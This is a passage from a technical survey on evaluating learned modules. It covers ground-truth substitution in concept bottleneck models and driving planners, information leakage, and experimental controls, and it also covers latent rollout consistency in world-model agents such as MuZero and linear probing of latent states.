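In both examples the downstream module has co-adapted to the encoder, to its units in (a) and to its noise in (b). The encoder doesn't have to adapt in return. In (b) it could have been fixed from the start, and the downstream module would still have learned to rely less on its output.

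### Unfamiliar inputs and co-adaptation

Much of the evidence on substituted inputs comes from concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict a set of named attributes, called concepts, and then predict the final answer from those predictions. Because each concept has its own slot in the interface, an experimenter can overwrite any of them with its true value at test time. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports doing this in two tasks. One was grading the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and the other was identifying 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wing is red.

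They trained their models in three ways. In an independent model, f learns from true concepts, although it receives predicted ones in normal use. In a sequential model, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In a joint model, f and g learn together by minimizing the sum of the task loss and λ times the concept loss.

On the X-rays, the sequential and joint models did slightly better in normal use, with a root mean squared error of 0.418 against 0.435 for the independent model. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten concepts with their true values, the independent model had the lowest error. This matches example (b), where each downstream module does best on the kind of input it learned from. Substitution still helped in general, and correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

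It failed in a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight (λ = 0.01), where substituting the true concepts slightly raised the error. Koh and colleagues found that this model's concept slots were less well aligned with their named concepts. As in example (a), f had learned to use a code that g had developed for the task.

True labels were also in the wrong format for some of the bird models. In the sequential and joint versions, f reads logits, the unbounded scores that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities. A true label of 1 means a probability of 1, which corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced a true label of 1 with the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in training, and a 0 with the 5th percentile. This keeps each number within the range f was trained on, though the combination of numbers may still be new. They also trained a joint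 model whose f reads probabilities, so that true labels could be inserted directly. It made more errors in normal use (22.4% against 19.9%) but responded better to corrections.

Substitution can work poorly even when a module was trained on the kind of inputs it is given. On the X-rays, corrections helped less when f was a single linear layer than when it was a small nonlinear network, even in the independent model, whose f was trained on true concepts. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this, but concluded that a model's accuracy on the task and on the concepts isn't enough to predict how well substitution will work.

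The inserted "truth" may also contain too much information. Koh and colleagues cleaned the noisy bird labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". All birds of a species then share one list of attributes, and correcting the concepts supplies f with information about the species as well as the bird in the photograph. Similarly, a simulator's saved state can include things an agent never observed. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic for this reason and because real experts make mistakes.

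### Information in soft predictions

A predicted concept can also contain more information than the true one, because a soft prediction is a score between 0 and 1, while a hard label is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution, the concept is whether x is positive, and g outputs the score 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Rounding this score at 0.5 always gives the correct label. Now suppose the task is to decide whether x is more than 1 away from zero. The true concept doesn't help, because positive and negative numbers are equally likely to be that far from zero. But the score determines x exactly, so f can learn to answer correctly in every case by saying "yes" for scores above 0.73 or below 0.27.

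If an experimenter replaces the scores with true labels, f receives only zeros and ones. It answers "yes" every time and is right in 32% of cases. Retraining f on the labels would raise its accuracy to 68%, which it would reach by always answering "no". g's concept predictions contained no errors, so the fall from 100% to 68% comes from lost information, and the further fall to 32% comes from inputs that f had never seen.

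Researchers call the extra content leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts. In the example above it is 0.90 bits, which is all the uncertainty there is.

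Leakage also occurs in trained networks. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that soft scores encode much more than the concepts, even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. One of its tests used the concepts "4" and "5" on images of handwritten digits. Random concepts also leaked, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this happens because the scores project the input onto a few directions, which preserves some of the input's structure.

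Training g before choosing a task, adding free dimensions for the extra information, and decorrelating the concepts each failed to fully prevent leakage in the 2021 experiments. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) added a leakage penalty to the training loss, which lowered its measure of task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. In the same experiments, a comparison model with independently trained parts stopped improving after several corrections and then got slightly worse. In Koh and colleagues' results, by contrast, independently trained models responded best to substitution, so the training scheme alone doesn't determine the outcome.

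Making f read hard predictions during normal use removes the extra information in the scores, so the test compares inputs of the same kind, but it also lowers accuracy. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an alternative that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. It treats the soft scores as probabilities, draws several sets of zeros and ones from them, and averages f's answers. f then receives only hard values, but the final answer still reflects g's uncertainty. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that models with hard concepts start with much lower accuracy than its own low-leakage models and improve slowly over the first few corrections, though they reach high accuracy once most concepts are correct.

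The hard format is common in self-driving systems. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) notes that perception modules typically pass on only the most likely class of each object, so the forecasting module treats an object that is probably a cyclist as if it were certainly one. True labels would resemble the inputs such a module usually receives, but they would express a level of certainty that is rare in the inputs of a module that receives class probabilities.

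### Errors that cancel

A planner that follows another car needs the gap between the two, which is the other car's position a minus its own position b. Suppose both position estimates come from a map that is shifted by a random error e with a variance of 1 square metre. The error cancels in the subtraction, (a + e) − (b + e) = a − b, so the gap is exact. If an experimenter corrects only the planner's own position, the gap is off by e and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1 square metre. Correcting both positions brings it back to 0.

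Nushi and colleagues observed something similar in their captioning system. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When that word was removed, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses. They point out that designers often tune later components to suppress the mistakes of earlier ones, so correcting an earlier component can expose failures that its mistakes had hidden.

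Retraining doesn't always repair the damage. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which two upstream classifiers make opposite errors and a downstream classifier combines their yes-or-no outputs into perfect predictions. When all of one classifier's errors are removed, the downstream classifier can no longer tell where the other is wrong, and retraining can't recover that information because it was contained in the removed errors.

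### Variables corrected one at a time

Modules often learn related variables together, so correcting only one can produce a combination that never occurs in training. If a bird model scores "red wing" and "black wing" separately, and an experimenter sets "black wing" to 1 without lowering a mistakenly high "red wing" score, f receives high scores for both colours. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting all the colours of a body part at once. Another solution is to use an autoregressive model, which predicts concepts in sequence and uses each to predict the next, so a correction can change later predictions.

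Extra channels make the problem harder. Many concept models have a residual, an unlabelled vector that gives f the information that the named concepts leave out. Suppose g misjudges whether a bird's wing is red in 10% of photographs, and the residual contains a flag that marks exactly those photographs. Then f can reverse the label whenever the flag is present and make no errors. If an experimenter corrects the labels but leaves the flag, f reverses the corrected labels, and its error rate rises from 0 to 10%.

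Researchers disagree about whether such leakage matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that it can be harmless if the interface meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain all the task-relevant information in the input that the concepts leave out. Localisation requires information about each concept to stay in that concept's own slot. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. It constructs cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, yet inserting the true concept raises the loss by an arbitrarily large amount. This is possible because the conditions restrict what the interface contains, but not how f responds to a combination of concept and residual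 that it has never received.

For a set S of corrected concepts, Verghese and colleagues define the harm as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

the expected loss after correcting S minus the loss with no corrections, holding the residual fixed. They then trained models on bird photographs, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 raised the loss by an average of 0.0198. Training f to perform well on fully corrected inputs turned this into a small benefit of 0.0019. Even so, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one stage at which the loss was higher than with no corrections.

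That percentage includes very small rises, and the largest rise along the way averaged 0.0054. A further penalty on every harmful step lowered this average to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Harm was more common when the chosen concepts left more of the task unexplained and f had to rely more on the residual. An experimenter who corrects three variables out of fifty and sees performance fall therefore can't conclude that correcting all fifty would hurt, or that g had those three right.

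### Driving with true perception

Driving simulators track the position and speed of every vehicle, so researchers can easily give a planner perfect perception. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) trained a planner of the same name to imitate an expert driver, using a list of nearby vehicles and the route ahead as input. It measured performance with a driving score out of 100, which combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

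| Result | With true objects from the simulator | With a perception module |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 81.36 | 57.66 |
| Route completed | 93.55% | 88.20% |
| Vehicle collisions per kilometre | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The gap of 23.7 points may come partly from the perception module's smaller field of view, as well as from its errors. The module detects vehicles only in front of the car and up to 16 metres to each side, whereas the simulator's list includes vehicles behind the car and up to 30 metres to the side. When Renz and colleagues removed the vehicles behind the car from the true list, the score fell by 8.5 points to 72.86. In a second planner, with a different architecture, narrowing the side view from 30 to 19.2 metres lowered the score by another 10.8 points. These losses might not add up in PlanT, but they suggest that much of the gap comes from vehicles outside the module's field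 of view rather than from vehicles it put in the wrong place. Giving PlanT only the true objects within that field of view would separate the two effects.

Renz and colleagues also hadn't tuned the perception module to PlanT, so part of the gap may come from a mismatch between the modules. The experiment provides little evidence about how a planner that had adapted to perception errors would respond to true inputs.

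The same benchmark contains a cleaner substitution at the next stage, prediction. A rule-based planner that is given the positions of all vehicles, and predicts that each will keep its current speed, scored 38.00. The expert follows the same general algorithm but is given the other drivers' actions, and it scored 76.91. With perception perfect in both cases, better predictions of traffic roughly doubled the score. The rule-based planner was too cautious and often got stuck, completing only 29% of its routes.

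Ground-truth inputs include only the variables that the interface carries. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that the original planner received no information about pedestrians or static objects because they were irrelevant to driving in that benchmark, and that its abilities are closely tied to the benchmark. Such a planner could hit a pedestrian even if every input it received were correct.

The benefit of true inputs also depends on the length of the test. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found that they help most over long drives, where errors have time to build up, and that good sensor-based systems remain competitive in short encounters. Comparing a planner's output with recorded human driving can also mislead. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a learned planner beat a simple rule-based one 0.52 to 0.30 on recorded data, but lost 0.47 to 0.73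 when each controlled the car. A substitution that makes a planner's outputs look more human may therefore not make it drive better.

### Controls

A sham substitution re-inserts the predicted value through the same route that the true value will take. If the experimenter's code reads the message, converts it and writes it back unchanged, the result should be identical to normal operation, and any difference points to a bug. A second version also converts the prediction to the true value's format. In the example with soft scores, this means rounding each score to 0 or 1 before inserting it. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 32%, the same as with true labels, so the whole loss is due to the format. The effect of correcting the variable is the difference between this second sham and the real substitution.

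When substitution helps, the experimenter should check whether the improvement depends on the meaning of the inserted values. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthened the concepts present in each image and compared this with a random permutation that attached concepts to the wrong slots but kept the number per image and their overall frequency. If a benefit survives this shuffling, it can't come from the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) inserted deliberately wrong values as well as correct ones. A module that relies on the named slots should perform better with correct values and worse with wrong ones, while a module that gets its information elsewhere should barely react to either. The paper cautions that this test measures how responsive a model is but doesn't directly measure leakage.

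Matched noise tests whether the upstream module's errors do damage only because of their size. The experimenter adds random errors to the true values, with the same distribution as g's errors but independent of everything else. In example (b), this reproduces the original error of 0.5, so the amount of noise explains the result. In the two-car example, independent errors with a mean square of 1 square metre in each position give a mean squared error of 2 square metres for the gap, whereas the learned estimates gave 0. The original errors were therefore related in a way that helped the planner.

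In a graded substitution, the experimenter moves from the prediction to the truth in steps, for instance by sending (1 − α)ĉ + αc and raising α from 0 to 1. The error is α² in example (a) and 0.25 + 0.25(1 − α)² in example (b), so it rises with α in (a) and falls in (b). For yes-or-no variables, intermediate values may be unfamiliar to the receiving module, so it is better to increase the number of corrected variables, though the order of correction then affects the curve. Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 bird concepts in random order to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about. *What data do we need for training an AV motion planner?* (2021) simulates several levels of perception quality, which gives a similar scale for a driving system.

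A large gain from perfect inputs doesn't mean that every improvement to the inputs helps, so it is important to test intermediate points too. Wu and colleagues studied a system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and uses it to detect cars. True depth raised one detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed cars and false alarms, from 39.91 to 68.06. But when they swapped in a depth module with a lower average error and retrained the detector, average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new module was more accurate at close range but less accurate at a distance, where most of the cars were.

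Comparing a frozen downstream module with a retrained one separates what the existing module can use from what the inputs make possible. In example (a), the frozen module gets worse while the retrained one stays perfect, which identifies a mismatch of units. But retraining can fail even when the inputs are better. After the same change of depth module, the average precision of a retrained pedestrian detector fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the evaluation covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians were spoiling training. When they removed those examples, switching to the new depth module raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20. Because the retrained module is a different module, its success is evidence about the information in the inputs, not about how the original agent works.

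A two-by-two design tests whether two learned parts depend on each other. The experimenter runs the system with both parts learned, with each one replaced by the truth in turn, and with both replaced. For the two car positions, the mean squared errors of the gap are:

| | Other car's position learned | Other car's position true |
|---|---|---|
| Own position learned | 0 | 1 |
| Own position true | 1 | 0 |

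If E_LL, E_TL, E_LT and E_TT are the errors in the four cells, with T for true and L for learned, the interaction is E_TT − E_TL − E_LT + E_LL. It is zero when the effects of the two corrections add up. Here it is −2, because each correction alone increases the error and adding the other reverses the increase. Someone who tried only single corrections would conclude that both estimates were better than the true values.

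In Nushi and colleagues' captioning system, correcting each of the three components separately raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, which sum to 27.5. Correcting all three together raised it by 29.1 points, to 86.9%. The effects nearly add up on average but depend strongly on each other in cases like the teddy bear, so the interaction is worth computing for individual inputs as well as for the whole test set. In an agent like MuZero, the two factors could be the information about the current state and the dynamics model. If true dynamics help only when the planner also receives the true state, the learned encoder was probably losing information that the true dynamics needed.

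## Comparing predicted latents with latents encoded from real outcomes

Ground-truth substitution needs a simulator or an interface with a known format, but a simpler check needs only recorded episodes. The experimenter encodes one moment of an episode and uses the dynamics model g to predict the latent state after the recorded action. The experimenter then encodes what the agent observed after that action and compares the two latents.

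### The commuting condition

In this section, f stands for the environment's true transition, so f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. Let r(s) be the latent that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. One can encode s and then predict, which gives g(r(s), a), or let the environment take its step and then encode the result, which gives r(f(s, a)). Encoding and stepping forward commute if the order makes no difference:

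g(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call this dynamics equivariance. They call a world model faithful if it meets this condition and r is also injective. Injective means that two different states never share a latent, so the latent loses no information about the state. Neither condition depends on reward, so a faithful model could be used for any task defined on the environment's states.

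To measure how far a model departs from equivariance, they use latent rollout consistency (LRC). For each evaluation episode e, they encode the start and let g run for H steps on its own predictions, following the recorded actions. This gives a predicted latent ẑ_e. Encoding the real observations up to step H gives the target z_e. Then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ_e ‖z_e − ẑ_e‖² / Σ_e ‖z_e − z̄‖²,

where z̄ is the average target over all episodes, and the sums leave out coordinates whose target never varies. A score of 1, or 100%, means exact prediction. A score of 0 means that g does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means that it does worse.

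The division matters because latents have no natural scale. Shrinking every latent tenfold cuts the squared error by a factor of 100 without making the predictions better, but it leaves LRC unchanged. *CARE-WM* (2026) and *Traj-LeWM* (2026) also divide their errors by the variance of the latents. *Traj-LeWM* does this separately for each dimension, so a dimension that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot, whereas LRC gives more weight to the dimensions that vary most.

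### Why a collapsed latent can pass

The constant encoder that LeWM's regulariser guards against satisfies the commuting condition perfectly. If every latent is the same vector c and g always returns c, both sides equal c. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020) noted that training on this condition can lead to this solution, especially when rewards are rare. They prevented it by pushing each prediction away from the latents of other randomly chosen states.

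LRC is undefined for a completely constant latent because the denominator is zero. Partial collapse is harder to detect from LRC. Suppose the corridor agent's encoder stored only which door is on the left, and g returned its input unchanged. The layout is fixed within an episode but varies between episodes, so LRC would be 100% at every horizon, even though the latent contained neither the key's colour nor the agent's position.

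A latent that holds only the turn and the position would also commute, but it would fail injectivity, because "red key, red door on the left" and "blue key, blue door on the left" both lead to a left turn. If the encoder added the layout, the latent would determine the key's colour and pass both conditions. An agent that stores the colour directly passes too. Each of these two latents is an invertible recoding of the other, so the conditions can't tell us whether an agent stores the turn or the colour.

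Experiments show a similar gap between how predictable latents are and how much they encode. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on CartPole, in which a moving cart must swing up and balance a pole. Its predictions one second ahead had an LRC of 88.9%, but a small network trained to predict the true state from its latents explained only 38.9% of the variance. They therefore added a retrieval test, in which the prediction must be closer to the encoding of the real outcome than to the encodings of 512 randomly chosen observations and the other moments of the episode. The model passed 37.0% of the time. The test detects latents that barely distinguish one situation from another, but it doesn't show that r is injective.

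### Reward and consistency in three agents

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simulated tasks: CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up and balancing a pole with a motor) and Reacher (moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). They chose simple tasks because a model that can't learn the dynamics of a pendulum is unlikely to learn harder ones. For each task, they trained four seeds of each agent from the true state, including velocities, and four from images. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes per task, each consisting of 100 random actions.

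DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images even though their latent predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. In later tests by Schmidt and colleagues, from the same research group, TD-MPC2 scored between 744 and 911 out of 1,000 on the three tasks, with an average LRC of 15.5% one second ahead. DreamerV3 scored between 668 and 899, with an average LRC of 52.3%.

Random actions alone can't explain these agents' poor predictions from images, even if they lead to situations the agents rarely met in training. When the same agents learned CartPole from the true state, their LRC on random episodes was over 95% at ten steps.

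LeWM is different because it learns no policy or value function that could make up for a bad model. To make it act, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added a planner that searches for actions whose predicted outcomes are close to the goal. LeWM earned little reward when given images as input, and they concluded that its predictions weren't good enough over the time the tasks require.

To find out what the encoders had captured, they trained small networks to read each physical variable from the latents. They expressed the errors as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were mostly between 0% and 7%, whether the agents learned from states or images. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were much larger for agents trained on images. A single image doesn't show how fast a pole is moving, so the encoder has to infer its speed from several frames.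 In CartPole, the prediction errors were also largest at high speeds.

### Adding velocities and scrambling the state

If missing velocities cause the poor predictions, supplying the velocities should improve them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole agents whose encoders received the true velocities of the cart and pole along with the images. During the test, g still predicted without further help.

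| Agent and input | LRC at 10 steps | Velocity decoding error |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3, images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3, images and velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2, images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2, images and velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWM, images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
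| LeWM, images and velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |

The velocities helped TD-MPC2 a lot and closed most of LeWM's small gap. They didn't help DreamerV3, possibly because its encoder received them but the part that predicts future latents did not. Better predictions increased reward only slightly, with LeWM's score rising from 151 to 178, compared with 757 when it learned from the true state. Ten steps of CartPole last only 0.2 seconds, and swinging up the pole takes much longer.

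A version of LeWM given one frame at a time shows why LRC and decoding should be used together. Its velocity error was 130%, worse than the shuffled control, yet its LRC at ten steps was 79.4%. TD-MPC2 with three frames scored only 29.6%, although its latents contained far more information about velocity. In each model, g predicts that model's own latents, so if the encoder leaves out a variable, g doesn't have to predict it.

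Images also differ from states in being a complicated function of the physical variables. To isolate this difference, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's five state variables through up to three layers of fixed, invertible mixing before the encoder received them. The mixing preserves the information in the state but makes it harder to untangle. LeWM's reward and LRC fell as the number of layers grew, and its planner solved the task only with no mixing or one layer. One layer is a linear map in their construction, so LeWM failed as soon as the mixing became nonlinear. This failure coincided with a small rise in position error, from about 0.5% with one layer to over 1.5% with two.

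### Corrupting the simulator

In a trained agent, a low LRC may come from the encoder, the dynamics model or both. To see the effects of each fault, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a CartPole agent with no learned model. At each decision, its planner draws 50 random action sequences, runs them in the true simulator, and executes the first action of the best one. They then added noise at 15 levels, either to the simulator's transitions or to the encoder, and repeated each run with three seeds. They measured the reward, the LRC at 30 steps, and how well a linear probe and a small neural network could decode the true state from the latents.

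| Fault | Reward | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy dynamics, latent equal to the true state | Falls | Stays perfect | Stays perfect | Falls |
| Noisy dynamics, latent a nonlinear mixture of the state | Falls | Poor even without noise | Stays perfect | Falls |
| Exact dynamics, noisy encoder | Can stay high | Stays high | Stays high | Collapses |

The probes did not detect the faulty dynamics, because they read the latent before g has predicted anything. The linear probe's poor score with the mixed state was not a sign of faulty dynamics, since the score was just as poor when the dynamics were exact. LRC fell in every case, and the reward also fell when the dynamics were noisy.

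With the noisy encoder, LRC collapsed even though the transitions were exact, because small errors in the starting latent grew over 30 steps. The reward could stay high, probably because the planner started again from a new observation after every action and so never relied on one prediction for long. A low LRC therefore shows that the encoder and the dynamics model don't fit together over that horizon, but it doesn't show that g is the faulty part or that the agent will plan badly.

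A high LRC can also mislead, because it covers only the situations in the evaluation episodes. Schmidt and colleagues trained one version of LeWM on Reacher that reached an LRC of 95.2% one second ahead and passed their retrieval test 85.6% of the time, but it scored only 21 out of 1,000 when it had to plan. They attribute this to measuring LRC on episodes of random actions, whereas the planner considers action sequences that lead to states rarely seen in such episodes. Another version, trained on different Reacher data, had an LRC of 0% on the same test episodes but reached 81.6% of nearby goals in the setting it was built for. An evaluation meant to assess planning should include the actions that the planner considers.

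The same group found that training models to predict further ahead helps. In one of their CartPole models, increasing the training horizon from 1 step to 20 raised LRC from 0% to 86.4%. Part of LeWM's weakness may therefore come from training it to predict only one step ahead.

### Drift in MuZero

MuZero's loss doesn't require the latents predicted by g to match the encoder's. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on CartPole and MountainCar. They took the actions of a successful episode and plotted two paths through the latent space, one from encoding each real observation and one from encoding only the first and predicting the later latents with g. The paths separated, and in repeated experiments the predicted latents occupied a completely different region from the encoded ones.

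The agents could still act on these predictions. When de Vries and colleagues let MountainCar agents see the environment only once every ten steps, all of them solved the task. One agent, trained with an extra penalty on the distance between predicted and encoded latents, solved it with one observation every 200 steps. Each of these results comes from a single training run. The penalty sped up learning in MountainCar but had no clear benefit in CartPole, and MountainCar agents trained without it reached the same final performance.

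In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues compared the two kinds of latent in larger games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder that turns latents back into boards or screens. In the Atari games, they also trained g's predictions to match the encoder's latents, so predicted latents may drift more in ordinary MuZero than they did in these agents.

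The errors generally grew with the number of predicted steps, but grew less in the board games. In the Atari games, the decoded predictions followed the real screens for five steps, the number MuZero is trained to predict, and then deteriorated. Comparing them with screens decoded from freshly encoded latents helps identify which module caused an error. In Breakout, the ball was missing from those screens too, so the encoder or the decoder lost it even without a prediction from g.

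### What a mismatch refutes

A defender of MuZero can object that a value-equivalent model only has to get rewards and values right, so its predicted latents need not match those encoded from real outcomes. Suppose the encoded latent z is a single positive number with mean 2 and variance 1. The dynamics model predicts the correct magnitude but always with a minus sign, and every module that reads a latent ignores the sign. All predicted rewards, values and policies are then exact. But the difference between target and prediction is 2z, with a mean square of 4 · (1 + 2²) = 20, so LRC is 1 − 20/1 = −19, or −1,900%.

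The model in this example simulates the environment, but its predicted latents use a different code from the encoder's. To check for this, an experimenter can fit a map from predicted to encoded latents on some episodes, then apply it to others and compute LRC. Here the map is a change of sign, and LRC rises to 100%. The map should be linear and the same for every action, because a more flexible one could learn the dynamics and hide g's errors.

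If the predictions still don't match and the encoder is sound, the label "simulates the environment" is wrong for the states and horizon tested. The label "supports good decisions" can still be right, because the mismatch may involve only details that don't affect reward. However, a model that does simulate the environment exactly also supports good decisions if it predicts rewards correctly. When g commutes exactly with the encoder in a deterministic environment and every reward prediction is correct, the encoder and g form an MDP homomorphism. Van der Pol and colleagues explain that the best policy in such a latent model is also the best in the environment. *Using Forwards-Backwards Models to Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2022) cites a related theorem, that every action has the same optimal value in the latent model as in the environment. Neither result requires r to be injective.

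To test whether a model supports good decisions, one can compare rewards and values and leave the latents out of it. This extends the one-step equality for value-equivalent models to a sequence of k actions, and compares

Σ γⁱu_i + γᵏv(ẑ_k) with Σ γⁱr_i + γᵏv(z_k),

where u_i and r_i are the predicted and real rewards, and both sums run from i = 0 to k − 1. In the example with the minus sign, the two sides are equal. The test should include actions that the agent rarely takes, since He and colleagues found MuZero's largest value errors there.

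Guei and colleagues compared the values of predicted latents with those of encoded ones and found that the errors mattered less than the drift might suggest. In Go, the value of a single predicted latent became less accurate with depth, but some values were too high and others too low, so averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate. Monte Carlo tree search uses such averages. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. Guei and colleagues argue that the search still finds the best action if the average error shrinks to zero, but they infer this shrinkage from their measurements and don't prove it. Results from longer searches only partly fit this argument. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search used thousands of simulations.

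A planner that only ranks its options doesn't even need exact values, because adding the same amount to every value leaves the ranking unchanged. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses a world model to rank candidate actions for robots, so it checks whether a value model ranks imagined outcomes in the same order as real ones.

Comparing values can miss errors, because the same function v scores both latents. If v is insensitive to a pawn that decides the game, the two values may agree and both be wrong. Comparing the predictions with the rewards that followed exposes such an error, provided that the agent continued with the policy whose value v estimates. Agreement is also weak evidence that the model would be useful for other goals. A MuZero model that correctly predicts values in ordinary chess could still be useless for a variant where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, whereas an accurate model of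 the board would need only a new reward.

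## Probing an interface for true variables

Two modules can agree perfectly about a latent state that omits much of the information about the game. To find out what an interface contains, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a known variable, such as the position of a ball, from a frozen latent state. Probes test whether the latent state encodes the variable, but testing whether a module uses it requires an intervention.

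### The procedure

1. Freeze the agent, run it for many episodes, and save the latent state z at every step.
2. At the same steps, save the true value y of each variable from the simulator.
3. Assign whole episodes to a training set, a validation set and a test set.
4. Fit a linear probe, ŷ = w·z + b. The usual method is ridge regression, which minimises Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖², where the second term discourages large weights. Fit a small neural network as well.
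5. On the test episodes, compute R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of y.

R² has the same form and scale as LRC, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than predicting the average. A negative score usually means the probe has overfitted its training data. For variables with a few categories, researchers report accuracy and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common category.

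The third step is easy to get wrong because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. For the corridor agent, the key's colour never changes during an episode, so if frames from one episode fall on both sides of the split, a probe can score well by identifying which episode a frame came from, even if z contains nothing about keys in general.

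### What a score means

A high score shows that a probe of that class can recover the variable from z, but a low score shows only that this class of probe failed with the data it had. In the corridor agent's task, for example, let k = +1 if the key is red, l = +1 if the red door is on the left, and t = +1 if the left turn is rewarded, and let each be −1 otherwise. The rewarded turn is then t = k·l, and the key's colour is k = t·l.

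Suppose z stores t and l in separate coordinates, and both layouts are equally common. Neither coordinate is correlated with k, so the best linear probe for the key's colour has an R² of 0. A small neural network can multiply the coordinates and reach an R² of 1. In an agent that stores k and l instead, a linear probe can decode the colour but not the turn. This difference is only a hint about which variable the encoder stores, because training doesn't determine the form of the code, and an encoder could store the colour in a form that no linear probe can read.

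Stronger probes have the opposite problem, because they can learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, a large network trained on Breakout screens would find the ball, but its success would reflect what the network had learned to compute rather than how the screens represent the ball.

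A high probe score doesn't show that the agent uses the variable, because an interface can contain information that the agent doesn't use. A low score doesn't rule out use either, since a policy network may depend on information that a linear probe misses.

### Controls

In a shuffled-label control, the experimenter pairs each latent with the label of another moment and retrains the probe. The test score should be about zero or below, and a clearly positive score points to a fault in the pipeline. Shuffling frame by frame doesn't reveal a split that puts neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets, because those frames no longer share a label. Swapping the labels of whole episodes does reveal it. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) scores probes against the shuffled control as 1 − (probe error)/(control error). This score can make a probe look better than it is, because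 an overfitted control does worse than guessing the average.

Probing a network with the same architecture but random weights shows how much the architecture alone contributes to probe accuracy. Random layers can preserve a lot of the input and mix it nonlinearly, which may be enough for a linear probe to succeed.

Fitting the same probe to the raw input shows how well it can read the variable before the network does any processing. An encoder can't add information to its input, so a gain over this control means the encoder made the variable easier to read.

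An agent has to infer some variables, such as an opponent's strategy. For these, the experimenter also trains a predictor on the facts the agent has observed, such as the opponent's past moves. If this predictor does as well as the probe, the agent may have stored only those facts, and the probe may be computing the variable from them.

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 categories. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random category and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences if it has memorised each word's category, which would be impossible if the labels were shuffled separately for each example. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

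| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

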